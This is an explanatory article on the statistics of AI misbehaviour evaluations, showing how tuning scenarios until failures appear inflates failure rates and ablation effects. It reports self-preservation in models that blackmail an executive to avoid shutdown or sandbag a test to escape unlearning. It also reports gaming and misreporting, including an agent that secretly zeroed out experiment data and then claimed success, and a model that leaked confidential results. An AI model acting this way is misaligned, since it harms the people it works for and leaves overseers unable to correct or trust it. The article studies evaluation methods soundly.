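# Correcting inflated effect estimates when AI misbehaviour evaluations are tuned until failures appear

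## Why are tests of AI misbehaviour edited until a failure appears, and what is measured afterwards?

An AI misbehaviour evaluation places a model in a simulated job and gives it a chance to do something the people it works for would disapprove of. The model may read a fictional company's email, run training code in a fictional laboratory or sort security alerts. Nobody tells it to misbehave, and the evaluator records whether it does. AI developers and government institutes use these tests to look for misbehaviour before a model receives real tools and permissions.

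Models seldom fail the first draft of such a test, so evaluators edit the simulated setting until a failure appears. They then remove parts of the setting, such as a threat or a conflict, to find out what caused the failure. Each step is reasonable by itself, but together they can exaggerate the effect of each part, because evaluators measure that effect in a setting they chose for producing failures.

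### The parts of a test

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 language models in eleven simulated settings. In one, an AI assistant reads a company's Slack messages and picks out those that the chief executive needs to see. One message recommends discontinuing the assistant, and the researchers test whether the assistant passes it on.

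An *environment* is the simulated setting, including its instructions, files, messages and tools. A *version* is one edited draft of an environment. A *run* is one complete attempt by a model in an environment, and two runs of the same version can end differently because language models generate text with some randomness. *Unsanctioned behaviour* is an action that the model takes on its own and that the people it works for would disapprove of, such as suppressing the Slack message. A run that contains it is a *failure*. Usually a second language model reads the transcript and decides whether the run is a failure, following a description that a human wrote. Järviniemi and colleagues avoid the more common word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model acts on values different from ours, and some of their failures may come from confusion about the task.

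The *failure rate* is the probability that a run contains the unsanctioned behaviour. Evaluators can only estimate it from a sample of runs. If 6 of 20 runs fail, the estimate is 30%, but another 20 runs of the same version could easily give 4 or 8 failures.

A *factor* is a feature of the environment that the evaluator can vary. The Institute's study had twelve, including whether the model faces replacement, whether its goal conflicts with the company's, whether a human will review its actions, and which date the calendar shows. A *configuration* is one combination of factor values within a version.

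### Why first drafts leave nothing to study

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in their first implementations. Some environments needed only a couple of modifications before failures appeared, but for others the team tried around a dozen or rewrote large portions of the text. Even the finished environments left many models unaffected. GPT-5 produced no failure in ten of the eleven, across 5,309 runs. Gerson Kroiz, Aditya Singh and colleagues (2026), who have built more than 20 environments to study why models take bad actions, report the same experience. They judge that early-2026 models do not show such behaviour consistently "without some degree of environmental contrivance".

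An evaluator could run the draft more often instead of editing it, but rare failures take many runs to find. If the true failure rate is one in a thousand, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. Studying the causes of such rare failures takes far more runs. For example, if removing a threat halves the failure rate from 40% to 20%, a standard sample-size calculation (80% power at the 5% significance level) gives about 80 runs with the threat and 80 without it. If the rate drops from 0.1% to 0.05%, the same calculation gives about 47,000 runs for each. If no failures appear in either set of runs, they can't be used to compare the two rates.

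Evaluators *tune* the environment by editing it in response to test results until failures appear. This brings the failure rate into a range where a few hundred runs are informative.

### Three documented searches

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, the model plays Alex, an assistant that oversees a fictional firm's email. The model learns from the emails that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair and will shut Alex down at five that afternoon. A run counts as a failure if the model tries to blackmail him.

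The researchers edited the text to make blackmail look like the only way for the model to protect its goals. They implied that employees had already tried and failed to change Johnson's mind, so an honest appeal looked futile. They made the chief executive and the board unreachable in the short term, so the model couldn't ask them to overrule Johnson. They also implied that his likely successors shared his beliefs, so getting him dismissed would achieve little.

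In an interview for Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, described how such edits came about. When the model planned to email the chief executive, the team added a line that put the chief executive on a plane. The model found another option, and the team removed that one too. This is a clear case of tuning, since the team made each edit in response to what the model had just done.

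Anthropic said it narrowed the choice to channel misbehaviour into a single, easily counted category and to make rates comparable across models. It repeatedly revised the prompts using two of its own models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, explicitly to make harmful behaviour more likely. It then ran each of the 16 models 100 times. With both a threat of replacement and a goal conflict present, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the same prompt, but its rate was 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

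GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta both reached rates of 80%, even though the team had not tuned the scenario against them. Anthropic had not expected it to carry over so well to other models. These results deserve some weight because a quirk of wording that worked only on Claude models would not have produced them. However, many models may respond to the same features of one contrived story.

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues describe two ways to get a usable environment. In one, the researcher writes the environment following certain design principles and revises it until models show the behaviour of interest. They advise trying a draft on several models, including the most capable ones available for study. If none of them shows the behaviour, the environment is "not ready for investigation", and the researcher should change the design or try other models. Under this rule, only versions that produce the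 behaviour go on to the stage where researchers investigate its causes.

The other route is to start with an environment that already produces the behaviour and then clean up that environment. The team's example is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. According to a file in the environment, a model that scores above 50% in arithmetic will not be deployed and will undergo "unlearning", a procedure that removes abilities. DeepSeek R1, which could score close to 100%, scored 50% or lower in 59.3% of runs. The team focused on R1 because this rate was far higher than those of other open-source models. When the team rewrote the text to make the user's wishes clearer, most of the sandbagging disappeared. These edits tuned the environment towards fewer failures, but the team had still picked both the case and the model for a high starting rate.

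Kroiz, Singh and colleagues also warn that some edits raise the failure rate by giving the model a cue. In one of their environments, the model has to report on every file in a directory. One file contains a note from a supposed earlier copy of the model, which warns that reporting certain files will lead to "corrective training" and recommends leaving the note out of the report. A model that omits the file may be protecting itself, or it may only be following the note's recommendation. An evaluator who looks only at the failure rate will tend to keep an edit like this.

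The third search was heavily automated. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new kinds of failure with Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the other characters in a scenario while the model under test does its job. The researchers thought of situations in which an agent could do harm, wrote them up as simulated deployments, ran them through Petri and read the transcripts. They turned transcripts with compelling evidence of misbehaviour into case studies. In the clearest case of sabotage, Gemini 3.1 Pro, working as a research agent on a fictional training project, objected to one of the experiments. It then zeroed out the data the experiment depended on, let the run finish and reported success.

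After the search, the team fixed the script and the auditor for each scenario, collected 20 runs per model, and had GPT-5.5 sort every transcript into an outcome category. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 took covert action in 1 of its 20, and the ten other models took none in a total of 200 runs. The team used Wilson intervals, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty in a proportion. These show that 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%, and 0 out of 20 with a rate as high as 16%. Lynch and colleagues therefore treat 20 runs as enough to show that a behaviour recurs in a model, but too few to rank models.

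They also caution that the search was "deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures". The scenarios often contain "details tailored to the models we were iterating against". Those models were mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the sabotage scenario, and mainly Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for a scenario about covering up fraud. A low failure rate for another model may therefore mean only that nobody looked for the wording that would have made it fail.

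In the scenario about leaking information from a laboratory, the rate of disclosure depended on the script. In the transcript that became the case study, Claude Opus 4.5 coached a hesitant employee towards disclosing confidential test results. The later measurement counted only cases where the model itself sent confidential information outside the company, and Opus 4.5 did this in none of 20 runs. Earlier scripts with a more active human go-between had produced higher rates of such disclosure from the same model.

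It is also less clear in Petri what counts as a version, because the auditor follows a written script but writes new messages for the characters in each run. Two runs share a plot but differ in much of their wording, so a version is the script together with the auditor's settings.

In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers first discover a behaviour with Petri and then measure it with Bloom, a tool that writes many scenarios around a behaviour the researcher specifies. For each model and behaviour, their published benchmarks used a set of 100 runs, generated three times. Using many scenarios makes the result less dependent on the wording of any one of them. Some tuning remains, because researchers adjust the settings and prompts on small samples before the large sweep, and Bloom writes its scenarios to elicit the behaviour.

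### Taking the environment apart again

Once a version of the test produces failures, evaluators usually look for the cause by *ablation*. They remove or change one factor, keep the rest the same, and measure how the failure rate changes.

Järviniemi and colleagues explain why a failure rate alone is not enough to show why a model misbehaves. Suppose a model resists shutdown in an environment that researchers built to bring out resistance. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or it may be so easy to manipulate that a well-crafted environment could lead it into almost any behaviour. Both explanations fit a high failure rate. An evaluator can distinguish them by removing the threat to the model, because a tendency towards self-preservation should then no longer cause resistance.

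In a second example, one model interferes with shutdown much less often than others. Its training may have weakened self-preservation, or it may have made the model reluctant to interfere with any process that humans have set up. Which of these happened affects how the model will behave when a threat to it looks nothing like a shutdown. To distinguish between them, an evaluator can compare runs in which interference would change the outcome with runs in which it would not.

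Anthropic ran ablations of the blackmail scenario with both a threat of replacement and a goal conflict, with each alone, and with neither.

The *odds ratio* is a better scale for such comparisons than the difference in percentage points. The odds of failure are the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. Suppose a model fails in 50 of 100 runs when a threat is present and in 20 of 100 when it is absent. The odds are 50/50 = 1 with the threat and 20/80 = 0.25 without it, so the odds ratio is 1/0.25 = 4. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the threat makes no difference. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes failures five times as common. The odds ratio is about 5.2 for the first rise and about 1.2 for the second.

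Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds ratio, here about 1.39, because effects on that scale add up. In the Institute's study the log-odds of failure take the form

log-odds = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂

where b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current setting. For a factor with two settings, the difference between its two contributions is the logarithm of its odds ratio. This is a logistic regression, and it allows an evaluator to vary all twelve factors at once and still estimate the effect of each.

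### What a tuned failure can establish

Researchers use these tests to make two kinds of claim, and tuning affects them differently. An existence claim is that a failure can happen, for example that a model sometimes resorts to blackmail in a certain kind of setting. An effect claim is that a factor makes the failure more likely by a certain amount, for example that the threat of replacement multiplies the odds of blackmail by four.

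Critics have faulted both. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. That field relied on impressive anecdotes. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. One of the paper's AI examples comes from the report that accompanied GPT-4, in which the model deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. Later retellings often omitted that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing for the model.

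Summerfield and colleagues also object that many studies do not test a hypothesis against a control condition. These studies report that a model sometimes departs from ideal behaviour, but random variation alone would produce some departures. For studies that give a model conflicting instructions, they propose a comparison in which the model is told to recommend one dessert and also informed that another is better. The model may waver between the two, and nobody would consider that a danger to humanity. If it wavers equally under a story about its own shutdown, the story is what makes the behaviour seem threatening. Summerfield and colleagues also write that the blackmail scenario blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so it reveals little about what the model would do in a less contrived setting.

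People who build such tests answer that they contrive the scenarios deliberately, because they are red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find out where it breaks. Transformer reported that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the blackmail study, replied that the study's origin in stress-testing was "extremely front-and-centre in all of our discussion". Lynch pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced.

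This is a sound defence of existence claims. Developers train models to avoid serious harm in general, and a single genuine counterexample disproves the claim that this training reliably succeeds, however many drafts the team needed to find it. The length of the search matters only for judging the rarity of settings that produce failures. Järviniemi and colleagues, who are otherwise strict about tuning, accept it when the purpose is to demonstrate that safeguards can fail.

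The counterexample has to be genuine. Summerfield and colleagues object to an early study of sandbagging on the grounds that a model that underperforms because it was instructed to has only followed instructions. The failure should also recur. They compare a single failure to a tennis player calling a good serve out once, because only repetition can distinguish cheating from an honest mistake. The blackmail scenario was run a hundred times per model, which is enough to show repetition within that scenario but not beyond it.

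The red-teaming defence does not cover claims about effects, which red-teaming studies also make. Anthropic found almost no misbehaviour after removing both the threat and the goal conflict, and concluded that the misbehaviour was "causally downstream of goal conflicts or threats to the models' autonomy". The complaint about missing controls hardly applies to this study, since the version without either is a control. But the team ran that control in an environment it had already tuned. It had edited the environment to stop the model from accepting replacement instead of resorting to blackmail, so the threat was evidently present during the editing.

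The effect claim often matters more for safety. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right questions are how likely a behaviour is, what makes it more likely and by what mechanism, because someone who understands the cause can prevent the behaviour. A developer who believes that threats of replacement drive blackmail will train models on such threats, but that training targets the wrong cause if the effect was mostly specific to one story about one executive.

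### Why a fair-looking comparison can mislead

Järviniemi and colleagues give an example of how the error arises. A team builds an environment that threatens the model with discontinuation, and sees no failures. It edits and re-runs the environment until some version produces them. Then it deletes the threat from that version, leaves everything else unchanged, and finds fewer failures. Some drop was to be expected even if the model is indifferent to its own survival, because the team selected the version with the threat for its results and applied no such filter to the version without it. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model acts to preserve itself, although that is the natural conclusion to draw.

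Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A measurement chosen for being extreme tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for people who write or review scientific manuscripts, gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers record the firing of many neurons before and after some manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by their initial activity, and those that began low now seem to respond with an increase. A neuron lands in the low group partly because its first reading happened to be low, so its next reading will probably be higher, whatever the researchers did in between.

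The guide classes this as *circular analysis*, or "double dipping", which means using the same data to decide what to look at and then to test it. A tuned evaluation can be circular even when a team collects entirely new runs for its ablation, because an earlier search may have selected the environment in which those runs take place.

When an estimate is chosen because it is large, it exceeds the true value on average. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions. When many bidders estimate the value of the same object, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most, and the winner pays too much. Similarly, when a version of a test is chosen because it produced the most failures, its observed failure rate exceeds its true rate on average.

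A version can produce the most failures through two kinds of luck. The first is *selection on noise*. If a team tries ten versions with identical true failure rates, one will have the highest count in its batch of runs by chance, and the team will keep it. Its advantage disappears when the team runs it again. The second is *selection on versions*. The true rates may differ because a certain phrase in an email happens to combine with the threat to make the model misbehave. A team that keeps the version with the most failures will then tend to keep that phrase too. These failures will recur in fresh runs, but they depend on the phrase, so the measured effect of the threat may be much smaller in the next environment someone writes.

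*Selective inference* is the branch of statistics whose methods are meant to stay valid when the data helped to choose the question. Some methods set aside part of the data for the final test, some adjust the calculation for how the choice was made, and related techniques pull large estimates back towards the average. Statisticians developed much of this for researchers who choose among variables or hypotheses within a dataset, whereas an evaluator who tunes a test chooses among drafts of a fictional workplace, often by judgement and one sentence at a time.

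## How much does a lucky batch of runs inflate the failure rate and the ablation effect?

Selection on noise is easiest to study when every version of an environment has the same true failure rate, p. If the evaluator keeps a version because its runs contained failures, any gap between its observed rate and p comes from luck, and the resulting inflation can be calculated with elementary probability. Real edits often do change the true rate, which causes a different inflation that fresh runs don't remove.

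### Batches with at least one failure

An evaluator runs a version n times and takes an interest in it only if at least one run fails. Over all possible batches, the observed failure rate averages p. Batches without a failure contribute zero to that average, so the other batches must supply all of it:

p = (chance of at least one failure) × (average observed rate in batches with at least one failure)

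A single run avoids failure with probability 1 − p, and all n runs do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and dividing by it gives

average observed rate, given at least one failure = p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 20 runs | Average observed rate in those batches | Overstatement | Same average with 100 runs |
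|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 5.0% | 50 times | 1.1% |
| 1% | 18% | 5.5% | 5.5 times | 1.6% |
| 5% | 64% | 7.8% | 1.6 times | 5.0% |
| 20% | 99% | 20.2% | 1.01 times | 20.0% |

The relative inflation is larger for rarer behaviours. A batch of 20 runs that contains a failure has an observed failure rate of at least 5%, so behaviours with true rates of 0.1% and 1% look almost equally common in such batches. Larger batches lower this minimum, but even with 100 runs it is 1%, ten times a true rate of 0.1%.

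Geneticists face the same problem when estimating penetrance, the probability that a carrier of a gene variant develops the disease. They usually find a rare variant through a patient, so every family in the data has at least one affected carrier. Paterson, Seok and Vieland (2023), in *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants*, simulated families with two siblings and estimated penetrance as simply the share of carriers who were ill. The estimate exceeded 70% even when the true penetrance was 5%. Two siblings are a very small batch, and often the patient who brought the family into the study is the only carrier.

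### A search through twelve versions

Evaluators usually want more than one failure before they trust a version. Suppose the true failure rate is 2% for every version, and the evaluator runs each version 20 times and stops at the first one with two or more failures. A batch of 20 runs has a 66.8% chance of containing no failures and a 27.2% chance of containing exactly one, so each version has a 6.0% chance of producing two or more.

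One version is unlikely to pass that filter by luck, but a team that keeps editing until failures appear, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, tries many versions. Even if the edits do nothing, the chance that at least one of twelve versions passes and seems to work is 1 − 0.94¹², or about 52%.

The passing version shows an average failure rate of 10.6%, more than five times the true rate. An average batch contains 0.4 failures. Batches with exactly one failure contribute 0.272 of that, so batches with two or more contribute the remaining 0.128. These make up 6.0% of all batches, so each contains 0.128/0.060 ≈ 2.13 failures on average, or 10.6% of its 20 runs.

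Now the evaluator deletes the threat of replacement from the passing version and collects fresh runs. Suppose the threat never affected the failure rate. The edited version fails in 2% of runs, like every other version, so the deletion seems to have lowered the failure rate by 8.6 percentage points. The corresponding odds ratio is about 5.8, but the true value is 1. If the evaluator collects only 20 fresh runs, there is a 67% chance that none of them fails, and deleting the threat will appear to have eliminated the failure.

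This mistake comes from using the discovery batch, the runs that led the evaluator to keep the version, in the comparison. If the evaluator had also rerun the version with the threat, both sets of runs would have averaged 2%. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 study by measuring failure rates only on runs collected after the search.

A longer search makes it more likely that some version passes, but it does not raise the average failure rate observed in the first version to pass. With forty versions, the chance of at least one pass is about 92%, and the first to pass still shows a failure rate of 10.6% on average. A longer search does raise the observed rate if the evaluator tries a fixed number of versions and keeps the one with the most failures. At a true rate of 2%, the version kept shows an average rate of 4.5% when the evaluator tries three versions and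 8.0% when the evaluator tries twelve.

Choosing the version with the highest observed failure rate also inflates the estimate when failures are common, although the table above looks reassuring in that case. If twelve versions all have a true rate of 30%, nearly every batch of 20 runs contains failures, but the highest of the twelve observed rates averages about 47%. Clinical trials and online experiments with several treatments have the same problem. *MUSE* (Xu, Qian and Gao, 2025), a paper on designing such experiments, gives a formula for the bias from picking the better-looking of two treatments. If the two are equally good and equally well measured, the winner's estimate is too high by about 0.56 standard errors on average.

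The evaluator could have spotted the inflation by checking the discarded batches. Suppose the eighth version passes in the 2% search. The seven before it contain about two failures in 140 runs, on average, and adding the winning batch makes about 4.2 failures in 160 runs. That is 2.6%, much closer to the true 2% than the winning batch's average of 10.6%. Pooling makes sense only if the edits did not change the failure rate, which the evaluator can't assume, since the edits were supposed to change it. But if the winner's failures could plausibly have occurred by chance at the early versions' failure rate, the evidence that the last edit did anything is weak.

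### Stopping as soon as something fails

Some evaluators run one version repeatedly until it fails, rather than fixing the batch size in advance, and report one failure in N runs. The estimate 1/N is also biased, even though the count includes every run.

The first failure comes on run k if k − 1 runs pass and the next one fails, which has probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p. The average of 1/N is therefore the sum of (1/k)(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p over all k. Since the series x + x²/2 + x³/3 + … equals −ln(1 − x), this sum comes to

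average of 1/N = −p ln(p) / (1 − p)

For p = 2% the result is about 8.0%, four times the true rate. Early failures cause most of the excess. About 18% of searches end within the first ten runs, and each of those reports a rate of at least 10%. Searches that run for hundreds of attempts report rates below 2%, but a rate can't fall below zero, so these low rates don't offset the high ones.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane studied this kind of sampling in *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945). He pointed out that a fixed sample size works poorly when the frequency is unknown. Counting 1,000 blood corpuscles measures a type that makes up 20% of the total with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is more precise than many purposes need. For a type that makes up 1%, the standard error is 0.31 points, nearly a third of the estimate. Counting until a set number of the rare type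 has turned up gives roughly the same relative precision whatever the frequency.

This method, inverse binomial sampling, needs its own estimator. If the evaluator stops at the r-th failure, on run N, the obvious estimate is r/N. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that the unbiased estimate is instead

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

We subtract one from both numbers because counting stops at the r-th failure, so the last run is always a failure and its outcome adds no evidence about the rate beyond its timing. The probability of stopping on run N is C(N − 1, r − 1)pʳ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʳ, where p is the true failure rate and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying this by (r − 1)/(N − 1) gives p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th failure comes on run N − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all values of N, so the estimate's expected value is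 p.

If the third failure comes on run 81, for example, the obvious estimate is 3/81 = 3.7% and Haldane's is 2/80 = 2.5%.

The formula is useless for an evaluator who stops at the first failure. With r = 1, it gives zero for every N above 1, and 0/0 if the first run fails. The only unbiased rule for r = 1 is to report 100% if the first run fails and 0% otherwise. If the true rate is 2%, about 2% of searches will report 100% and the rest 0%, so the average over many searches is correct but no single report is a useful estimate.

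Waiting for more failures makes the estimate more accurate but takes more runs. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2010) reports that the mean squared error of Haldane's estimator, relative to p², is below 1/(r − 2) when r is at least 3. With r = 10, the typical error is at most about 35% of the true rate. Reaching r failures takes r/p runs on average, which is 500 runs at a true rate of 2% and 10,000 at 0.1%. The guarantee also assumes that the evaluator chose r beforehand and that the version stays the same throughout, but every edit made during tuning changes the version.

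### Why error bars don't help

The interval that researchers normally report around a failure rate doesn't account for this kind of luck, though readers may expect it to. In the 2% search, 2 failures in 20 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 2.8% to 30.1%, which is very wide but still excludes the true rate.

The Wilson interval works as intended across all batches. At a true rate of 2%, 94% of batches have no failures or one failure, and their intervals contain the true rate, so coverage is close to the nominal 95%. Batches with two or more failures produce intervals that lie entirely above the true rate. The search keeps only those batches, so the interval is wrong for every batch that an evaluator would go on to study.

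The bootstrap, another common method, also fails to account for the search. It draws many new batches at random from the observed runs, with repetition, and uses the spread of their failure rates to measure uncertainty. If 2 of the 20 observed runs failed, the middle 95% of these batches have failure rates from 0% to 25%. That range includes 2% only because 20 runs provide so little information, and the resampled rates still average 10%. The bootstrap imitates the randomness of running the chosen version again, so to account for the search it would have to start from all the versions and repeat the choice each time.

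Significance tests do give some protection, because luck of this kind will rarely produce a significant result from two small batches. Suppose the winning version failed in 3 of 20 runs and the ablated version in 0 of 20. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.23, so a careful evaluator would not claim to have found an effect. The winning version would need 5 failures against 0 of 20 to bring p below the usual 0.05 threshold. At a true failure rate of 2%, only about 1 in 26,000 batches of 20 runs would have 5 or more failures.

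The protection weakens if the evaluator uses more runs for the ablation than for the discovery. Three failures in 20 against 4 in 200 gives p ≈ 0.02, even though 4 in 200 is exactly the 2% rate at which every version fails. More often, though, the problem is the reported effect size, because a reader who sees "15% with the threat, 0% without" will remember those numbers regardless of the test result.

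### Significance as a filter

Reporting only significant ablations adds another selection effect. With 20 runs per condition, Fisher's test gives a significant result at the 5% level only if the observed failure rates differ by at least 25 percentage points. If a threat truly raises the failure rate by 5 points, from 5% to 10%, any significant result in the right direction overstates the effect by at least five times.

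Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this overstatement the *exaggeration ratio*. It is the average absolute size of the estimates that reach significance, divided by the size of the true effect. It depends mainly on *power*, the probability that a study of a given design will reach significance. At 80% power the ratio is only 1.12. For instance, with 80 runs on each side, a true drop from 40% to 20% would appear as a drop of about 22 points, on average, in the results that reach significance. The ratio becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and it rises steeply as power falls further.

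One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Support for Barack Obama had moved by only 7 points over the entire 2012 campaign, so they took 2 points as a generous guess at the true difference. A study with that standard error would then have a power of 6%. Its significant results would overstate the effect 9.7 times on average, and 24% of them would point in the wrong direction. Gelman and Carlin also argue that a significant result from a weak study isn't especially impressive for being hard to get, because only an exaggerated estimate could have reached significance.

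The calculation needs a guess at the true effect from outside the data, and its practical usefulness is open to doubt. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, admitted that he recommends these tools to others but would not typically use them himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, given how firmly the original article had recommended the calculation. For AI evaluations the outside guess is hard to make, since few ablations exist to base it on. Still, an evaluator can try several plausible effects, and with 20 runs on each side most of them imply that any modest effect that reaches significance will be badly overstated.

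### What happened in genetics

This kind of inflation has been widespread in genetics. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people at hundreds of thousands of sites and reports the variants whose association with a disease or trait passes a strict significance threshold. Follow-up studies in the 2000s often failed to confirm the results. Zöllner and Pritchard (2007), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, cite an analysis of 301 studies covering 25 sites in the genome. For 24 of the 25, the first study had reported a higher odds ratio than the later ones supported. Yet 11 of the sites did seem to be linked to disease, so the inflation was not confined to false discoveries.

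In Zöllner and Pritchard's simulations, the uncorrected effect was too large by 20% on average, with the worst inflation in studies of low power. *The projack*, a paper on correcting such estimates, describes a psoriasis study in which researchers tested 480,000 variants in about 2,750 people and then checked ten of the strongest in 10,000 others. All ten odds ratios moved closer to 1, but the shrinkage was uneven, and the variant with the largest initial odds ratio, 2.78, moved comparatively little.

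Zöllner and Pritchard warn that a replication will almost certainly be too small if its sample size is based on the first study's uncorrected odds ratio. An evaluator who plans an ablation from a lucky batch has the same problem. If the failure rate seems to be 10%, the standard sample-size calculation gives about 430 runs with the factor and as many without it to detect a factor whose removal halves the rate. If the true rate is 2%, detecting a halving takes about 2,300 runs per condition, and a study with 430 has only a 23% chance of detecting the effect. The evaluator may then wrongly conclude that the factor does nothing.

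Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, measured how much of the replication failure in genetics came from selection. They collected 100 papers on traits such as height that reported enough detail, covering 1,652 separate genetic sites that the original teams had tried to replicate. Based on the uncorrected first estimates, 1,498 of these should have replicated at the ordinary 5% level, but only 793 did. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 888, which accounts for most of the gap.

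Part of the remainder came from papers that overstated the size of their replication samples. In 39 papers that reported these sizes properly and drew their discovery and replication samples from people of similar ancestry, the correction predicted 458 replications and Palmer and Pe'er counted 457. When the replication sample had a different ancestry, the strongest signals replicated less often than even the corrected estimates predicted. Neighbouring variants are inherited together in different patterns in different populations, so a variant that marks a disease gene in one group may mark it poorly in another, however many people the first study included.

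## Why can an ablation effect stay inflated even after thousands of fresh runs?

Fresh runs measure one version of an environment more precisely, but they can't show how typical that version is. Every later run keeps the wording that made the model fail, so even a careful measurement can still contain the mistake that Järviniemi and colleagues warn about.

Suppose the email announcing the model's replacement is the only one in the inbox flagged urgent. News of the replacement doesn't affect how the model behaves, but urgency makes it act rashly. Deleting the email also removes the urgency, so the model fails less often. In another version of the test, the announcement appears halfway down a newsletter. The model rarely fails there, and deleting the announcement changes little. A team looking for failures will keep the version with the urgent email and drop the one with the newsletter.

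### How wording inflates the effect

A simple model shows how large this bias can get. For each version, write

log-odds of failure = b + cF + u

Here F is 1 if the threat is present and 0 if it is absent. The baseline b is the log-odds of failure without the threat in an average version, and c is the threat's average effect over all the versions the team could have written. The last term, u, is the effect of a version's particular wording. It equals u₁ with the threat and u₀ without it, because the surrounding text can affect the model differently when the threat is removed. Across versions, u₁ and u₀ both average zero and have the same standard deviation, τ. Their correlation, ρ, measures how much of a version's wording effect remains after the ablation.

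With enough fresh runs, the evaluator learns c + u₁ − u₀ for the chosen version almost exactly. In a version picked at random, u₁ and u₀ cancel on average. They don't cancel if the team tried K versions with the threat present and kept the one with the highest failure rate. Let e_K be the average of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. If the wording effects are normally distributed, the winner's u₁ averages τe_K. Only a fraction ρ of that remains after the ablation, so u₀ averages ρτe_K. The difference between them adds to the measured effect:

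average measured effect = c + (1 − ρ)τe_K

For twelve versions, e_K is about 1.63. With τ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the inflation is 0.81 on the log-odds scale, so a threat with no general effect (c = 0) shows an odds ratio of about 2.3.

Suppose the average version fails in 1.8% of runs. The best of twelve will typically fail in about 8.5% of runs with the threat and 4.0% without it. If the evaluator collects 10,000 fresh runs with the threat and 10,000 without it, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio will be about 2.0 to 2.6. More runs would narrow the interval around 2.3, even though the threat's odds ratio across versions is 1.

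The estimate of 2.3 is correct for that one environment. The threat more than doubles the odds of failure there, and a company that used exactly this inbox would reduce failures by removing the email. The evaluator's mistake is concluding that threats of replacement double the odds of misbehaviour in general. Across all the versions of the environment the team could have written, this threat raises the failure rate as often as it lowers it, but about four in five searches of this kind end with a version in which it raises the rate.

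The odds ratio that a factor with no general effect would show, on average, depends on the length of the search and on ρ (with τ = 1):

| Versions tried | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

These values of τ and ρ are only illustrations, and real tuning is messier than picking the best of K independent drafts. Evaluators read transcripts and edit in response, so a dozen edits may raise the failure rate more than a dozen random drafts would. Comparing small batches has the opposite effect, because the team sometimes keeps a version that doesn't have the highest true failure rate. When failure rates are near 30%, for instance, 20 runs estimate the log-odds with a standard error of about 0.5, which lowers the 2.3 to about 2.1 even though the ablation uses fresh runs. The factor (1 − ρ) doesn't depend on these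 details. As long as the team judges versions only by runs with the threat, the bias is (1 − ρ) times the average u₁ of the versions it keeps.

### Larger edits look more causal

The correlation ρ depends partly on how much text the ablation changes. If the threat is one sentence, deleting it leaves nearly everything else that made the version produce failures, so ρ will be close to 1 and the bias will be small. If the threat runs through a dozen emails, removing it means rewriting the inbox. The new text then shares little with the old, so ρ falls and the failure rate drops back towards that of an average version. Factors that take many paragraphs to describe will therefore seem to matter more than factors that take one line, even if neither matters.

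In the environments that Järviniemi and colleagues built, goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs. The cues about whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything, which they call action efficacy, were subtler. For example, a single line might warn that a human reviews emails before they leave the company. They found large effects for goal conflict and small ones for efficacy, but caution that models may have overlooked the subtler cues. If a team had tuned its environments with all these factors switched on, selection would produce the same pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced that risk by testing their edits on randomly sampled configurations.

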